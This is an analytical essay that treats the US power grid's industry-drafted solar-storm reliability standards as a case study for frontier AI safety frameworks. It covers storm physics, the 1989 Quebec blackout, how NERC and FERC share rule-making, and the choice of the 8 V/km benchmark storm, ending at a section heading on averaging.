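# Industry-written reliability standards for rare catastrophes: the power grid's solar-storm rules as a model for frontier AI safety frameworks

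## Solar storms, the power grid and who writes its safety rules

A geomagnetic disturbance, or solar storm, happens when charged particles from the sun disturb the earth's magnetic field. A severe one can drive stray current through high-voltage lines and transformers, black out a region, and in the worst case ruin equipment that takes a year or more to replace. American power companies must prepare for such storms under binding rules that they largely write themselves. The electricity industry drafts and votes on the rules through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and a government agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves them or sends them back. The history of these rules bears on whether the public can trust firms to write the rules for a catastrophe that almost never happens. Preparation costs money every year, but in nearly all of those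 years a firm that skips it will look no worse than one that prepares.

People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Developers of the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have written frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. Some laws now refer to these frameworks, and proposals from 2026 would put a supervised industry body in charge of binding rules, much as NERC is for the grid. As with the grid, the feared harms are rare or without precedent, and the people who understand the systems best tend to work for the firms. The grid has had this arrangement for about twenty years. Its solar-storm rules are a useful test case because no storm as severe as the one they prepare for has struck the American grid in that time, so people have had to argue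 about the rules without seeing them tested by such a storm.

### From the sun to the transformer

A solar storm starts with an eruption on the sun that sends particles toward the earth. They take 17 to 96 hours to arrive, according to the primer in FERC's *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016), the order that approved the main solar-storm standard. The particles strengthen electric currents in the upper atmosphere, mostly at high latitudes, which makes the magnetic field at the ground below fluctuate.

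A changing magnetic field induces an electric field along the earth's surface. Engineers call this the geoelectric field and measure it in volts per kilometre (V/km). Its strength depends on the storm, on how close a place lies to the magnetic pole, and on how well the rock conducts electricity down to depths of hundreds of kilometres. Poorly conducting rock gives the stronger field, which seems backwards at first. The reason is that currents in the ground oppose the change that produces them, so ground that conducts well cancels more of it. In the simplest model, with uniform ground and a magnetic field that swings as a sine wave, the amplitude is

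E = B × √(ω / (μ₀σ))

where B is the size of the magnetic swing, ω its angular frequency, σ the conductivity of the ground and μ₀ a physical constant. Take a swing of 500 nanotesla, about one per cent of the earth's own field, with a period of five minutes. Over rock with a conductivity of 0.001 siemens per metre, the formula gives about 2 V/km. Over ground that conducts a hundred times better, it gives 0.2 V/km. (The storm that NERC later chose as its benchmark has a reference peak of 8 V/km.)

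An electric field of 2 volts per kilometre in the ground adds up to 200 volts along a 100-kilometre power line that runs in the same direction as the field. Transmission lines have very low resistance, to limit power losses, and many of the large transformers at their ends have windings connected to the earth. Current can therefore rise through one transformer, run along the line, descend through the other and return through the ground. If this loop has a resistance of 2 ohms, 200 volts will drive 100 amperes around it, or about 33 amperes in each of the line's three phases. This is called geomagnetically induced current. It varies over seconds and minutes, while the grid's own current reverses direction 120 times a second, so it affects a transformer much as direct current would.

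Transformers work poorly when direct current flows through them. Normally, alternating current in one winding magnetises a steel core first one way and then the other, which induces a voltage in a second winding. Steel is heavy and expensive, so designers size the core to peak just short of saturation, where it can hold hardly any more magnetism. A direct current adds constant magnetism in one direction, so the core saturates during part of one half of each cycle and stays well below saturation during the other half. The winding therefore draws a brief, large spike of extra current sixty times a second.

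Most of the damage follows from that spike. It lags the voltage by a quarter of a cycle, so the transformer absorbs reactive power, which does no useful work but which the grid needs to hold up its voltage. When hundreds of transformers do this at once, the voltage sags across a whole region. Because the spike is jagged, it also contains harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid's 60 hertz. Protective relays can react to harmonics as they would to a fault and switch off healthy equipment, including the capacitor banks that operators need to support the voltage. The magnetism that the saturated core cannot carry spreads into the tank walls, clamps and windings and heats them, which can char the paper insulation.

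Engineers therefore fear two different outcomes. In a voltage collapse, the loss of reactive power and the false relay trips bring the grid down within a minute or two. Most of the equipment survives, and operators can usually restore power in hours or days. Lasting transformer damage develops more slowly, since metal takes minutes to heat, but repairs may take many months because the largest units are built to order and few utilities keep spares. Better relay settings and operating procedures do much to prevent a collapse, while preventing transformer damage may require buying new hardware. A firm that has to pay for prevention therefore has a reason to prefer the view that collapse is the main danger, though this doesn't make the view wrong.

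### Quebec, March 1989

The standard example of a collapse is the blackout of 13 March 1989 in Quebec. The province sits on the poorly conducting rock of the Canadian Shield. Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, drew much of its power from dams on the La Grande river, roughly a thousand kilometres north of Montreal, and sent it south over 735-kilovolt lines. Lines that long cannot hold their voltage unaided, so Hydro-Québec relied on static compensators, which supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second.

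At 2:44 in the morning a strong swing in the magnetic field sent induced current through the network. Transformers saturated, harmonics spread, and the protection on the compensators misread the harmonics. The first compensator shut down at 2:44:17 and the seventh and last at 2:45:16. Without them the voltage fell, and about eight seconds after the last one tripped, the lines from La Grande began to disconnect. The system lost about 9,450 of the roughly 21,500 megawatts it was generating. Automatic equipment cut off customers to match demand to supply, but not fast enough, and the rest of the network collapsed within about 25 seconds. The whole sequence took around a minute and a half, which left operators little time to act. About six million people lost power. Nine hours later Hydro-Québec had restored about 83 per cent of the load.

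Hydro-Québec lost some equipment, including two transformers at La Grande, mainly to the voltage surge when the network broke apart rather than to slow heating. The same night in New Jersey, induced current overheated a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant, and the owner had to replace it. The grid around Salem stayed up. Both sides of the later argument could cite 1989 partly because the grid collapse and the serious heat damage happened in different places. After the collapse, Hydro-Québec changed the protection settings on its compensators and put series capacitors, which block direct current, on its long lines. Most American utilities had not experienced a comparable disaster.

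### How the industry came to draft the law

In 1989 no American utility had a legal duty to follow any common reliability rule. Utilities had founded NERC's predecessor in 1968, after a 1965 blackout in the Northeast, and it ran on voluntary criteria. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces how that changed. First and Faugust are FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity, so their account is informed and reflects a regulator's perspective. They write that the early system depended entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. That was a reasonable basis for a system of interconnected grids, because one company's failure can black out the next. But competition came to the industry in the 1990s, and neighbouring companies could then also be rivals.

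In 1997 a panel that NERC had convened recommended mandatory standards, enforced by an independent body with federal oversight. The model was the securities industry, where exchanges and dealers' associations police their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission. NERC and the trade associations then negotiated a text for Congress, and NERC's board approved it on 1 February 1999. Several bills included the language, but none passed.

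On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the outage. Trees had grown into power lines, control-room tools had failed, and operators lacked training. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. First and Faugust note that Congress adopted the industry's consensus language almost verbatim.

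So the industry drafted much of the statute that now lets it draft the standards. In its favor, the industry was asking for binding rules and penalties, which firms rarely do, and it had been asking for years before the blackout made them popular. But it also chose its own form of oversight, one in which engineers at a federal agency do not write the rules.

FERC certified NERC as the national Electric Reliability Organization on 20 July 2006, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009, as NERC recounts in a later filing. NERC first submitted 107 standards. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of them and, in the same order, told NERC to improve 56 of those.

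### What FERC may do, and what it may not

The text of section 215, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, gives FERC a specific set of powers over reliability standards:

- It may approve a proposed standard if it finds the standard "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". The standard binds nobody in the United States until then.
- If it disapproves of a proposal "in whole or in part", it must remand it, which means sending it back to NERC for further consideration.
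- It may order NERC, on its own initiative or after a complaint, to submit a new or changed standard that "addresses a specific matter".
- It may review, change or set aside the penalties that NERC imposes, and it may investigate and penalise a grid company independently of NERC.
- It must approve any change to NERC's own rules of procedure, and it may propose such changes itself.

FERC cannot write the standard itself. If it objects to one sentence, it has to return the whole document and wait. In 2020, for instance, it objected to NERC's grounds for retiring one requirement of a standard and, according to First and Faugust, concluded that it had to remand the entire standard. Neither FERC nor NERC may use Section 215 to order new power plants or transmission lines, or to regulate local distribution. These limits do not cover devices that protect existing equipment, and the solar-storm orders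 depend on that distinction.

The law also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it judges the content of a standard, though not when it judges the effect on competition. How much weight is due has been much disputed. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (Moot, 2010) points to a tension in the text, in that FERC may not rewrite a standard but may demand a modification on a specific matter, and a sufficiently specific demand comes close to rewriting. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024), by three law professors who want more public control of the grid, describes the deference FERC owes as unusually stringent. FERC has read the clause more narrowly. It has maintained since 2006 that due weight creates no presumption in NERC's favour, and in 2010 it added that if NERC does not explain its technical reasoning, there is nothing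 to give weight to.

FERC's conduct fits the narrower reading better. By First and Faugust's count, it had remanded only three standards by 2025, but that is weak evidence of timidity because FERC had another way to get changes. It could approve a standard, so that some rule took effect, and order NERC to fix it in the same document. Between January 2007 and March 2016, FERC issued 819 such directives in 76 orders. It also tells NERC that any fix it suggests is only an example, and that NERC may propose an alternative that works as well. This keeps FERC within the statute and leaves NERC real room to argue.

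The power to order a standard matters most for rare disasters, because an industry may never propose one itself. FERC has ordered standards this way only a handful of times, including for solar storms. First and Faugust infer from these cases that FERC steps in when a threat is serious and FERC doubts that NERC will deal with it in time.

### How a standard gets made

A standard begins with a request, which anyone may submit. The Standards Committee, which the industry elects, decides whether to accept the request and appoints a drafting team, mostly engineers on loan from grid companies. The team posts its draft for public comment, usually for 45 days, and the ballot opens towards the end of that period.

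NERC weights the ballot by segment. Voters belong to one of ten segments, among them transmission owners, generators, power marketers, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. NERC calculates the share of yes votes among those who voted yes or no in each segment, then takes a weighted average across segments. A segment with ten or more such voters has a weight of 1, and a smaller one has a weight of 0.1 per voter. To pass, the draft needs a two-thirds majority on this weighted count, and at least three-quarters of those who signed up for the ballot must respond. Suppose that 60 transmission owners vote yes and 40 vote no, all four members of a consumer segment vote yes, and nobody else votes. The draft would fail on a simple count, with 62 per cent, but it passes because the weighted result is (0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / 1.4, or 71 per cent.

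The weighting keeps the most numerous kind of company from outvoting the rest, but it doesn't come close to balancing industry and the public, because most of the segments consist of companies that buy, sell or move electricity. Taking part also takes time. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) estimates that nine current projects will need 20,630 hours from the members of their drafting teams, and that each voting organisation spends about ten hours on every round of comments. A large utility can assign someone to that work, but most consumer groups can't. NERC's *Comment Report* (2023) on changes to the process itself contains 46 sets of responses, from people at about 89 companies.

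Between 82 and 85 per cent of initial ballots on draft standards failed in each year from 2024 to 2026, much as before, but the failure rate for third ballots rose to 59 per cent in 2026, from 46 per cent historically. After a failed ballot, the team revises the draft and it goes to another vote. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) reports that a revised standard on physical attacks against substations won 12 per cent approval in mid-2024, then 47, then 57, and finally 79 per cent in May 2026. A standard on monitoring computer networks, which FERC had ordered with a deadline, got 84 per cent at the first attempt. A firm federal deadline does seem to help people reach agreement sooner, though two cases are weak evidence and the network-monitoring change was narrower.

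After the ballot, the draft goes to NERC's board of trustees, which the law requires to be independent of the grid companies. If the board adopts it, NERC files it with FERC. For an important standard, FERC then publishes a notice of what it intends to do, takes comments and issues a final order. For the main solar-storm standard, this last stage took twenty months, from January 2015 to September 2016, and drew comments from 28 organisations. Once a standard is in force, NERC and six regional bodies audit companies against it. In 2025, FERC itself could impose penalties of up to about $1.58 million per violation per day.

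The obvious weak point is that voters can keep rejecting a standard. In March 2010 FERC complained that voters had used the process to stall a change it had ordered, and required NERC to find a way around this. NERC and the trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC could choose how to respond to an order but had to respond. This led to Rule 321 of NERC's procedures, which applies when the normal process does not produce a draft that answers a FERC order. The board may then send the draft back with instructions, hold a technical conference and a new vote with a pass mark of 60 per cent, or have NERC's staff or the Standards Committee prepare a compliant draft.

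The board first used Rule 321 in 2024, when a standard on how solar, wind and battery plants must behave during grid faults had failed several ballots and a FERC deadline was close. NERC held the conference, and a revised draft passed the ballot, so the board didn't need to override the voters. The board used the rule again in 2025, for a cold-weather standard. The threat of its use may still have influenced voters during the thirteen years before 2024, though nobody can show how much. The rule applies only when FERC has ordered something, so the board cannot use it to save a standard that FERC never asked for and the industry voted down.

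NERC is now rebuilding this process, mainly to make it faster. Its board set up a task force in February 2025 and accepted its unanimous recommendations a year later. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, lists a review of priorities twice a year, a wider pool of experts, fewer ballots and a fast track for urgent projects. Early rounds would only gather comments, and a final ballot would confirm agreement. The draft rules would also abolish the Standards Committee and merge some segments. If large and small electricity users become one segment, and generators and marketers another, users will have one of eight segments instead of two of ten. NERC plans to put the new rules to its board in spring 2027 and expects the full system to be running by the end of that year.

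Some AI companies will soon deal with this process directly. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to address the risks that data centres and similar "computational loads" pose to the grid, and on 21 October NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of registered company for their owners and operators, the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report noted. Registered companies must follow the standards that apply to their category. NERC began work on the first standards for these companies in March 2026 and aimed to submit them to its board in December, which would be very quick compared with its past work.

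### What would count as capture

Critics of arrangements like this one usually call them regulatory capture, the shaping of a rule or regulator to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for the idea in 1971, arguing that industries tend to acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. An agency that gets all its data from the firms, and hires from the same small pool of engineers, may come to see the problem as the firms do.

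The law openly invites industry influence over NERC's standards, so the fact that companies wrote a standard does not prove capture. A weak standard does not prove it either, because drafters can honestly underestimate a danger. A persuasive case needs to show that the rule falls short of what the public interest required, that the shortfall favours the industry, and that the industry's influence caused it. The last part is usually the hardest to show, because the same engineers supply both the influence and the expertise.

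Macey and colleagues set out three conditions under which self-regulation should work. The industry needs knowledge that outsiders lack, its members need a reason to police one another, and either its interests must match the public's or someone must be able to hold it accountable. Nuclear power is the usual example of success, because a meltdown at one plant could ruin every other operator. Macey and colleagues argue that NERC once met these conditions reasonably well but no longer does. Utilities now compete with newer firms, still dominate NERC, and have a motive to favour standards that suit their existing plants. This evidence concerns renewable energy, so it does not apply directly to solar storms, which threaten old and new firms in much the same way. For storms, the third condition is the doubtful one. A utility bears some of the losses from a blackout, but its customers bear far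 more, and the gap grows as the outage lasts longer. Even a well-run firm could therefore rationally spend less on preparing for a once-in-a-century storm than the public would want.

NERC's handling of winter weather shows how hard it can be to tell capture from misjudgment. After a cold spell knocked out power plants in the Southwest in 2011, NERC began work on a winter standard. It dropped the project after an advisory body, the Reliability Issues Steering Committee, ranked extreme weather a low priority in 2013 and judged voluntary guidelines adequate. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas forced the largest controlled power cut in American history, and hundreds of people died. First and Faugust call the 2013 decision one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. The decision spared generating companies an expense, as capture would predict, but a committee that had simply misjudged a rare event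 would have done the same. Under the reforms now in progress, a new subcommittee of that same steering committee will decide which standards projects go ahead.

### The solar-storm orders and standards, 2013–2020

FERC identifies its orders by number, and NERC identifies its standards by code. In the codes, EOP stands for emergency operations, TPL stands for transmission planning, and the last digit is the version.

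| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | FERC's Order 779 directs NERC to write solar-storm standards in two stages |
| June 2014 | Order 797 approves EOP-010-1, on operating procedures during a storm |
| January 2015 | NERC files TPL-007-1, on assessing the grid against a benchmark storm |
| May 2015 | FERC proposes to approve TPL-007-1 and to order changes |
| September 2016 | Order 830 approves TPL-007-1 and directs NERC to revise the benchmark, add repair deadlines and require data collection |
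| January 2018 | NERC files the revised standard, TPL-007-2 |
| November 2018 | Order 851 approves TPL-007-2 and directs further changes on repair plans |
| February 2020 | NERC files TPL-007-4 |
| March 2020 | FERC approves TPL-007-4 |

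## The order to write a standard, and the operating rule that came first (2010–2014)

When FERC proposed solar-storm standards in October 2012, engineers broadly agreed that a severe storm could black out a large part of the country. They disagreed about how many large transformers it would ruin, and therefore about whether the outage would last days or years.

### The dispute over transformers

The alarming estimate came from *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (Kappenman 2010), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory often cited as Meta-R-319. John Kappenman, an engineer at the consultancy Metatech, ran simulated storms through a model of the American high-voltage grid. The model calculates the geoelectric field from magnetic readings at observatories and the conductivity of the ground in each region. It then applies that field to a circuit model of the 345-,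 500- and 765-kilovolt lines to calculate the current in each transformer and the reactive power the transformer absorbs.

Kappenman measured a storm by how fast the magnetic field changes, in nanotesla per minute (nT/min). Quebec's grid collapsed in 1989 at about 480 nT/min. Observatories in Denmark, Sweden and Finland recorded roughly 2,000 to 2,700 nT/min in storms between 1982 and 1991. Kappenman estimated, partly from anecdotal evidence, that a storm in May 1921 peaked at nearly 5,000 nT/min.

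Kappenman used these readings to estimate roughly how often such storms occur. A disturbance of about 2,400 nT/min seems to strike somewhere on earth about once in ten years. The intense part of such a storm spans about a third of the globe's longitudes, so it should fall on North America about once in thirty years. He reasoned similarly from the storms of 1859, 1921 and 1940 that a disturbance of 1921's size should occur about once in a hundred years. He conceded that checking this last figure would arguably take more than 150 years of continuous readings, which nobody has.

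To estimate damage, he used the transformer that failed at Salem in 1989 as a benchmark. By his model, it had taken 950 ampere-minutes of induced current, meaning current multiplied by the time it flowed. In a simulated one-in-thirty-year storm, about 216 large transformers took more than that. For the one-in-a-hundred-year storm, he counted the transformers that would carry at least 90 amperes per phase. Lowering the threshold to 30 roughly doubled the count. Even the 90-ampere count included 94 transformers that connect power plants to the grid in the northeastern quarter of the country. Those 94 carry about 15 per cent of the region's generating capacity. Replacing so many would take more than a year of the world's production of such units. In its summary of the series that includes this study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned that a storm like those of 1859 or 1921 could cut off power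 to as many as 130 million Americans, and that recovery could take several years.

The 216 transformers would face worse conditions than one that failed, but they wouldn't necessarily all fail, because designs vary a great deal. Kappenman wrote that some transformers had carried more than 30 amperes per phase without signs of lasting damage, while others had failed at much less. He also wrote that he could predict a collapse of the grid with more certainty than permanent damage to its equipment.

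NERC's conclusion was much milder. It formed a task force on solar storms in early 2011, and a year later the group's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* (2012) gave voltage instability from a loss of reactive power as the most likely worst case. NERC's press release, *Loss of Reactive Power, Voltage Instability Most Likely Outcome from GMD* (2012), added that a collapse could follow if operators failed to spot and manage the problem. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy notes that NERC expected a severe storm to damage only older transformers, and that the Department of Homeland Security had identified Kappenman as the only source of the more extreme estimates. Both sides had a financial interest, since utilities would have to pay for protective hardware and Kappenman analysed storms for a living.

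David Roodman, an outsider with no such stake, later reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy. *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (Roodman, 2015) concluded that some researchers had overestimated the risk. In a companion blog post, Roodman (2015) examined "Kappenman's factor of 10", the idea that the worst storms could be about ten times as strong as the one in 1989. Kappenman's own figures give reason to doubt it. The factor compares the highest value for 1921 with the roughly 480 nT/min recorded in Quebec and the eastern United States in 1989. But Denmark recorded about 2,000 in the same storm, and 1921 was only about two and a half times as strong as that. Kappenman could fairly reply that North America escaped the worst of 1989 and may not escape next time, but the strength of that reply depends heavily on how wide the most intense area is. He simulated a band 5 degrees of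 latitude deep and 120 degrees of longitude wide. If real peaks are more local, far fewer transformers would be exposed to them.

Roodman also disputed the most widely quoted odds. The astronomer Peter Riley had calculated in 2012 that a storm as big as the one in 1859 had a 12 per cent chance of occurring in any decade. Roodman explains in Open Philanthropy's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* that Riley had assumed a power law, under which extreme events are fairly common, and that the data better fit a distribution with a much thinner tail. Even so, he wrote in *Coming down to earth* (2015) that he could not rule out "a blackout spanning states and lasting months". Kappenman's numbers were therefore probably too high, but nobody could have proved that in 2012.

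### Why FERC did not wait for agreement

FERC held a technical conference on the threat in April 2012. Steven Naumann, speaking there for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, said it would be premature to decide on mandatory rules before anyone had completed system-wide studies. FERC published its proposal that October, received 62 comments, and issued Order 779 on 16 May 2013.

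In its order, *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013), FERC avoided the dispute over transformers. Both sides accepted that a storm could collapse the grid, and FERC held that "even the lesser consequence" of a blackout without lasting damage justified a standard. FERC could cite its opponents, the trade associations, which had written that they strongly agreed with NERC's finding on voltage collapse and had acknowledged that no existing standard expressly required steps against solar storms. The only requirement that mentioned such storms was that regional coordinators make sure grid operators knew of forecasts.

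FERC also rejected the argument that it first needed a scientific consensus or a particular cost-benefit showing. It must have a reasonable basis for its actions, but the statute lets FERC decide when a new standard is appropriate.

To show that Kappenman wasn't alone in worrying about damage, FERC quoted a 2010 report, approved by NERC's board, on transformers whose copper windings had melted. The quoted sentences match Kappenman's study almost word for word, so they hardly count as independent support. FERC's decision didn't depend on them, though, because the risk of a blackout was enough to justify it.

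Utilities, large industrial customers and state regulators all objected. The trade associations argued that the science was too unsettled for a standard, and that with the crude tools available companies might adopt fixes more dangerous than the storm. ELCON, which represents large industrial users of electricity, also raised unresolved technical questions, and the national association of state utility regulators wanted better evidence on costs and benefits. Industrial users pay the bills and state regulators are supposed to protect those who do, so utilities' concern for their profits does not fully explain the opposition. Several commenters wanted NERC's task force to finish its work first, including its work on whether standards were needed at all.

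NERC supported the order. It called the proposed deadlines aggressive but promised to meet them, and asked mainly that FERC not prescribe particular equipment. It also encouraged FERC to let its staff take an active part in the drafting, and FERC answered that its staff would take part as observers.

The order required NERC to write standards in two stages. The first standard had to make companies adopt operating procedures for storms, because they could do that quickly. The second had to make them assess their equipment and systems against a benchmark event, and draw up a plan if they found a problem. FERC let NERC choose the benchmark, provided that NERC could justify it technically. The Electric Infrastructure Security Council had suggested a storm twice as large as the largest expected, as a safety margin.

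FERC required companies to consider not only operating procedures and training in their plans, but also measures such as devices that block induced current, tougher specifications for new equipment, or ways to isolate old equipment that wasn't worth refitting. Many commenters read this as an order to buy blocking devices, and FERC clarified that it was not. A company could rely on procedures and training if its assessment verified that they would be enough, and it needed no plan at all if the assessment found no vulnerability. The order would therefore require companies to protect their systems only if the benchmark storm, which the industry would define, was severe enough for some systems to fail the assessment.

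### What EOP-010-1 requires

NERC's board approved the first-stage standard, EOP-010-1, on 7 November 2013, and NERC sent it to FERC the following week (NERC, 2013). The standard gave duties to the 16 reliability coordinators, which watch over large regions, and to transmission operators, which run the lines within them.

- A reliability coordinator must pass on forecasts and current information about space weather.
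- It must also keep a plan that coordinates the storm procedures of the operators in its region.
- A transmission operator must have a procedure that sets out how it receives space-weather information, what its staff will do under which predetermined conditions, and when they will return to normal operation.

When a storm warning arrives, an operator might start up idle generators so that equipment elsewhere carries less load, free up capacity on running generators to supply more reactive power, lower the system's voltage, or switch vulnerable equipment out. NERC's interim report had listed such steps, but EOP-010-1 doesn't require any of them. NERC argued that a single set of actions would ignore differences in geology, location and network layout. That is a reasonable point, because the geoelectric field varies so much with the rock.

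This flexibility comes with little outside scrutiny. If one company plans to switch off a line that its neighbour is counting on, the coordinator must spot the conflict and have them resolve it. But the coordinator does not review the technical side of a procedure, which stays with the company that wrote it. FERC estimated the paperwork at 20 hours of engineering time for each coordinator or operator, or $238,800 a year for the whole country, so the rule can hardly have required much analysis.

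The standard covers a transmission operator only if its area contains a transformer with a grounded high-voltage winding above 200 kilovolts. It leaves out generator operators, which run power plants, and balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand matched from moment to moment.

### What critics said it left out

Most of the criticism came from people who thought the threat was severe, including Kappenman and the Foundation for Resilient Societies, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection of the grid. The Foundation wanted FERC to remand the standard, but FERC approved it without changes on 19 June 2014, in Order 797. FERC's *Reliability Standard for Geomagnetic Disturbance Operations* (2014) answers the objections at some length.

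On the 200-kilovolt limit, the Foundation pointed out that utilities had reported trouble in 1989 with voltage-supporting equipment running at between 100 and 200 kilovolts. Another commenter, SmartSense, cited a test at Idaho National Laboratory in which simulated storm currents had disturbed two 138-kilovolt transformers. FERC replied that nobody denied some effect at lower voltages. NERC had modelled part of the eastern grid with and without its 115- and 161-kilovolt lines and had found only a small difference. FERC added that an operator covered by the standard must write its procedure for its whole system, including the lower voltages. FERC's argument was stronger, at least for a rule about procedures.

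FERC's answer on power plants is less convincing. It accepted that the transformers connecting plants to the grid are vulnerable, as Salem's had been. NERC had left generator operators out of the standard because some of them lacked the technical basis to act alone, and FERC agreed, noting that it had no evidence of how many had equipment to measure induced current. Generator operators would act when a coordinator or transmission operator told them to. EOP-010-1 doesn't require anyone to install such equipment, and the Foundation complained that grid operators would have to act blindly without it. So the standard excused generator operators partly for lacking instruments that it could have required. FERC said that monitoring belonged in the second stage.

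The other main objection was about time. Satellites give 15 to 60 minutes' warning of a severe storm, and the Foundation doubted that coordinators could reach everyone by voice in that time. FERC noted that coordinators often have to respond to emergencies with little or no warning. George Baker, an individual commenter, raised an objection that was harder to answer. He argued that operators would be reluctant to cut off customers for a storm that might turn out to be mild. FERC replied only that procedures were never meant to be a complete solution and that it had weighed such concerns in Order 779. In a collapse as fast as Quebec's, a procedure helps little unless staff act on the warning, before they see any trouble.

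The Foundation asked for a rehearing, which FERC denied later in 2014. The group challenged the 200-kilovolt limit again in the second-stage standard, which kept it, and FERC replied that it had dealt with the issue in Order 797 and saw no basis for revisiting it. As a result, the limit NERC had set for an undemanding rule about procedures also applied to the much more demanding rule about equipment.

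### What the order achieved, and what it cost in time

Without Order 779, a binding rule by 2014 would have been very unlikely. The trade associations thought solar-storm standards were premature, and NERC's task force was still studying whether to have any. The order settled that question and gave NERC deadlines.

| | First stage: procedures | Second stage: assessment and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline FERC proposed in 2012 | 90 days | 6 months |
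| Deadline FERC set in 2013 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Date the deadline fell | 22 January 2014 | 22 January 2015 |
| Date NERC filed | 13 November 2013 | 21 January 2015 |

FERC gave the extra time because companies objected to the shorter deadlines, which NERC had promised to meet. The extra time made little difference in the first stage, where NERC filed less than four weeks after the original 90 days would have ended. In the second stage it added a year, and NERC used all but one day of that year.

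Part of that year would probably have been needed no matter who wrote the standard. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission, expected that companies would not have adequate thermal models of transformers until the end of 2014 at the earliest, and FERC's engineers would have had the same problem. The longer delays came after the drafting. FERC took twenty months to approve the second-stage standard, and it accepted NERC's proposal to phase in the requirements over five years. Under that schedule, the requirement to do a full vulnerability assessment would take effect on 1 January 2022, more than nine years after FERC's first proposal.

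That schedule weakens FERC's case for approving EOP-010-1 as it stood. FERC had answered several critics by saying that the second stage would bring fuller protection. That would be a good answer if the second stage were a year or two away, but until the 2020s the main binding protection would be procedures that each company had written and judged for itself.

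## Choosing the benchmark storm

The second-stage standard, TPL-007-1, requires grid companies to simulate the benchmark storm on a computer model of their network at least once every five years. FERC had left the choice of storm to NERC, and NERC's drafting team chose one with a reference peak of 8 V/km.

### How the drafting team reached 8 V/km

The team first chose how rare a storm to plan for, settling on one that should occur about once in a hundred years. NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016), the team's technical paper, points out that utilities design their lines for winds and ice loads that occur once in fifty years, so the choice looks cautious by comparison. There is still a case for planning for something rarer, because a severe solar storm could strain much of the continent at once, while an ice storm damages one region. A transformer that stays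 in service for forty years has about a one-in-three chance of going through a hundred-year storm.

The choice probably excludes the most famous storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859. The team cited estimates that a storm like the one of March 1989 occurs once every 30 to 100 years, and one like Carrington once every 70 to 600 years. It concluded that storms like the 1989 one are probably more common than the benchmark storm, and that storms like Carrington are probably rarer.

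For data, the team turned to IMAGE, a network of 31 stations in northern Europe that record the earth's magnetic field. It used readings taken every ten seconds from 1993 to 2013, in three steps:

1. It calculated the electric field that each station's magnetic readings would have induced in ground like Quebec's. The magnetic readings show what the currents overhead were doing, and the ground model turns them into volts per kilometre. Quebec's rock conducts poorly, so this gives results near the high end.
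2. It sorted stations into four groups, each covering a square about 500 km wide, and averaged the field strength across each group at each moment. This is spatial averaging.
3. It counted how often these averages had reached each level, drew the counts as curves, and extended the curves by eye to the level that should occur once in a hundred years. The result was a range of 3 to 8 V/km, and the team took the top of it.

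The team then checked the result with extreme value analysis, which estimates values larger than any in a record. Of the four models it tried, it preferred one that used daily peaks above 1 V/km and allowed for the sun's 11-year cycle. That model gave a central estimate of 3.7 V/km for the hundred-year storm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reached 5.77 V/km. On that evidence, 8 V/km is generous. A model that used only the highest value of each year had a much wider interval, up to 12.3 V/km, but the team set it aside because it left most of the data unused.

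That preference was defensible, but a confidence interval of this kind covers only chance variation around the pattern the model assumes, not the possibility that the greatest storms behave differently from those in the record. The IMAGE data don't even include the storm that blacked out Quebec, because they start four years after it.

### Fitting the storm to a place

A company does not test its grid against 8 V/km unless it happens to sit far enough north on ground like Quebec's. The current version of the standard, TPL-007-4, has the formula in an attachment. In NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, the peak field for a given area is

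E = 8 × α × β (V/km)

where α adjusts for latitude and β for the ground. The latitude factor follows the curve

α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L)

where L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees, measured from the magnetic pole and not the geographic one. The factor cannot fall below 0.1 or rise above 1. It is 1 at 60 degrees and beyond, 0.5 at 54 degrees, 0.3 at 50 degrees and 0.1 at 40 degrees. The ground factor is 1 for Quebec's rock and ranges from 0.21 to 1.17 elsewhere.

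Take a utility in the hills west of Philadelphia, at a geomagnetic latitude of about 50 degrees. It lies in the Piedmont, the belt of old hard rock east of the Appalachians, which has the highest ground factor in the table. Its benchmark field is

8 × 0.3 × 1.17 = 2.8 V/km

This field would drive about 47 amperes per phase through a 2-ohm loop with 100 kilometres of line, like the one described earlier. A utility at the same latitude with a ground factor of 0.33 would plan for only 0.8 V/km.

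The latitude factor alone reduces the benchmark electric field by 70 per cent at 50 degrees geomagnetic latitude. An error in this factor would matter a great deal to East Coast cities, but most of the public argument was about the reference field of 8 volts per kilometre.

### The argument over averaging

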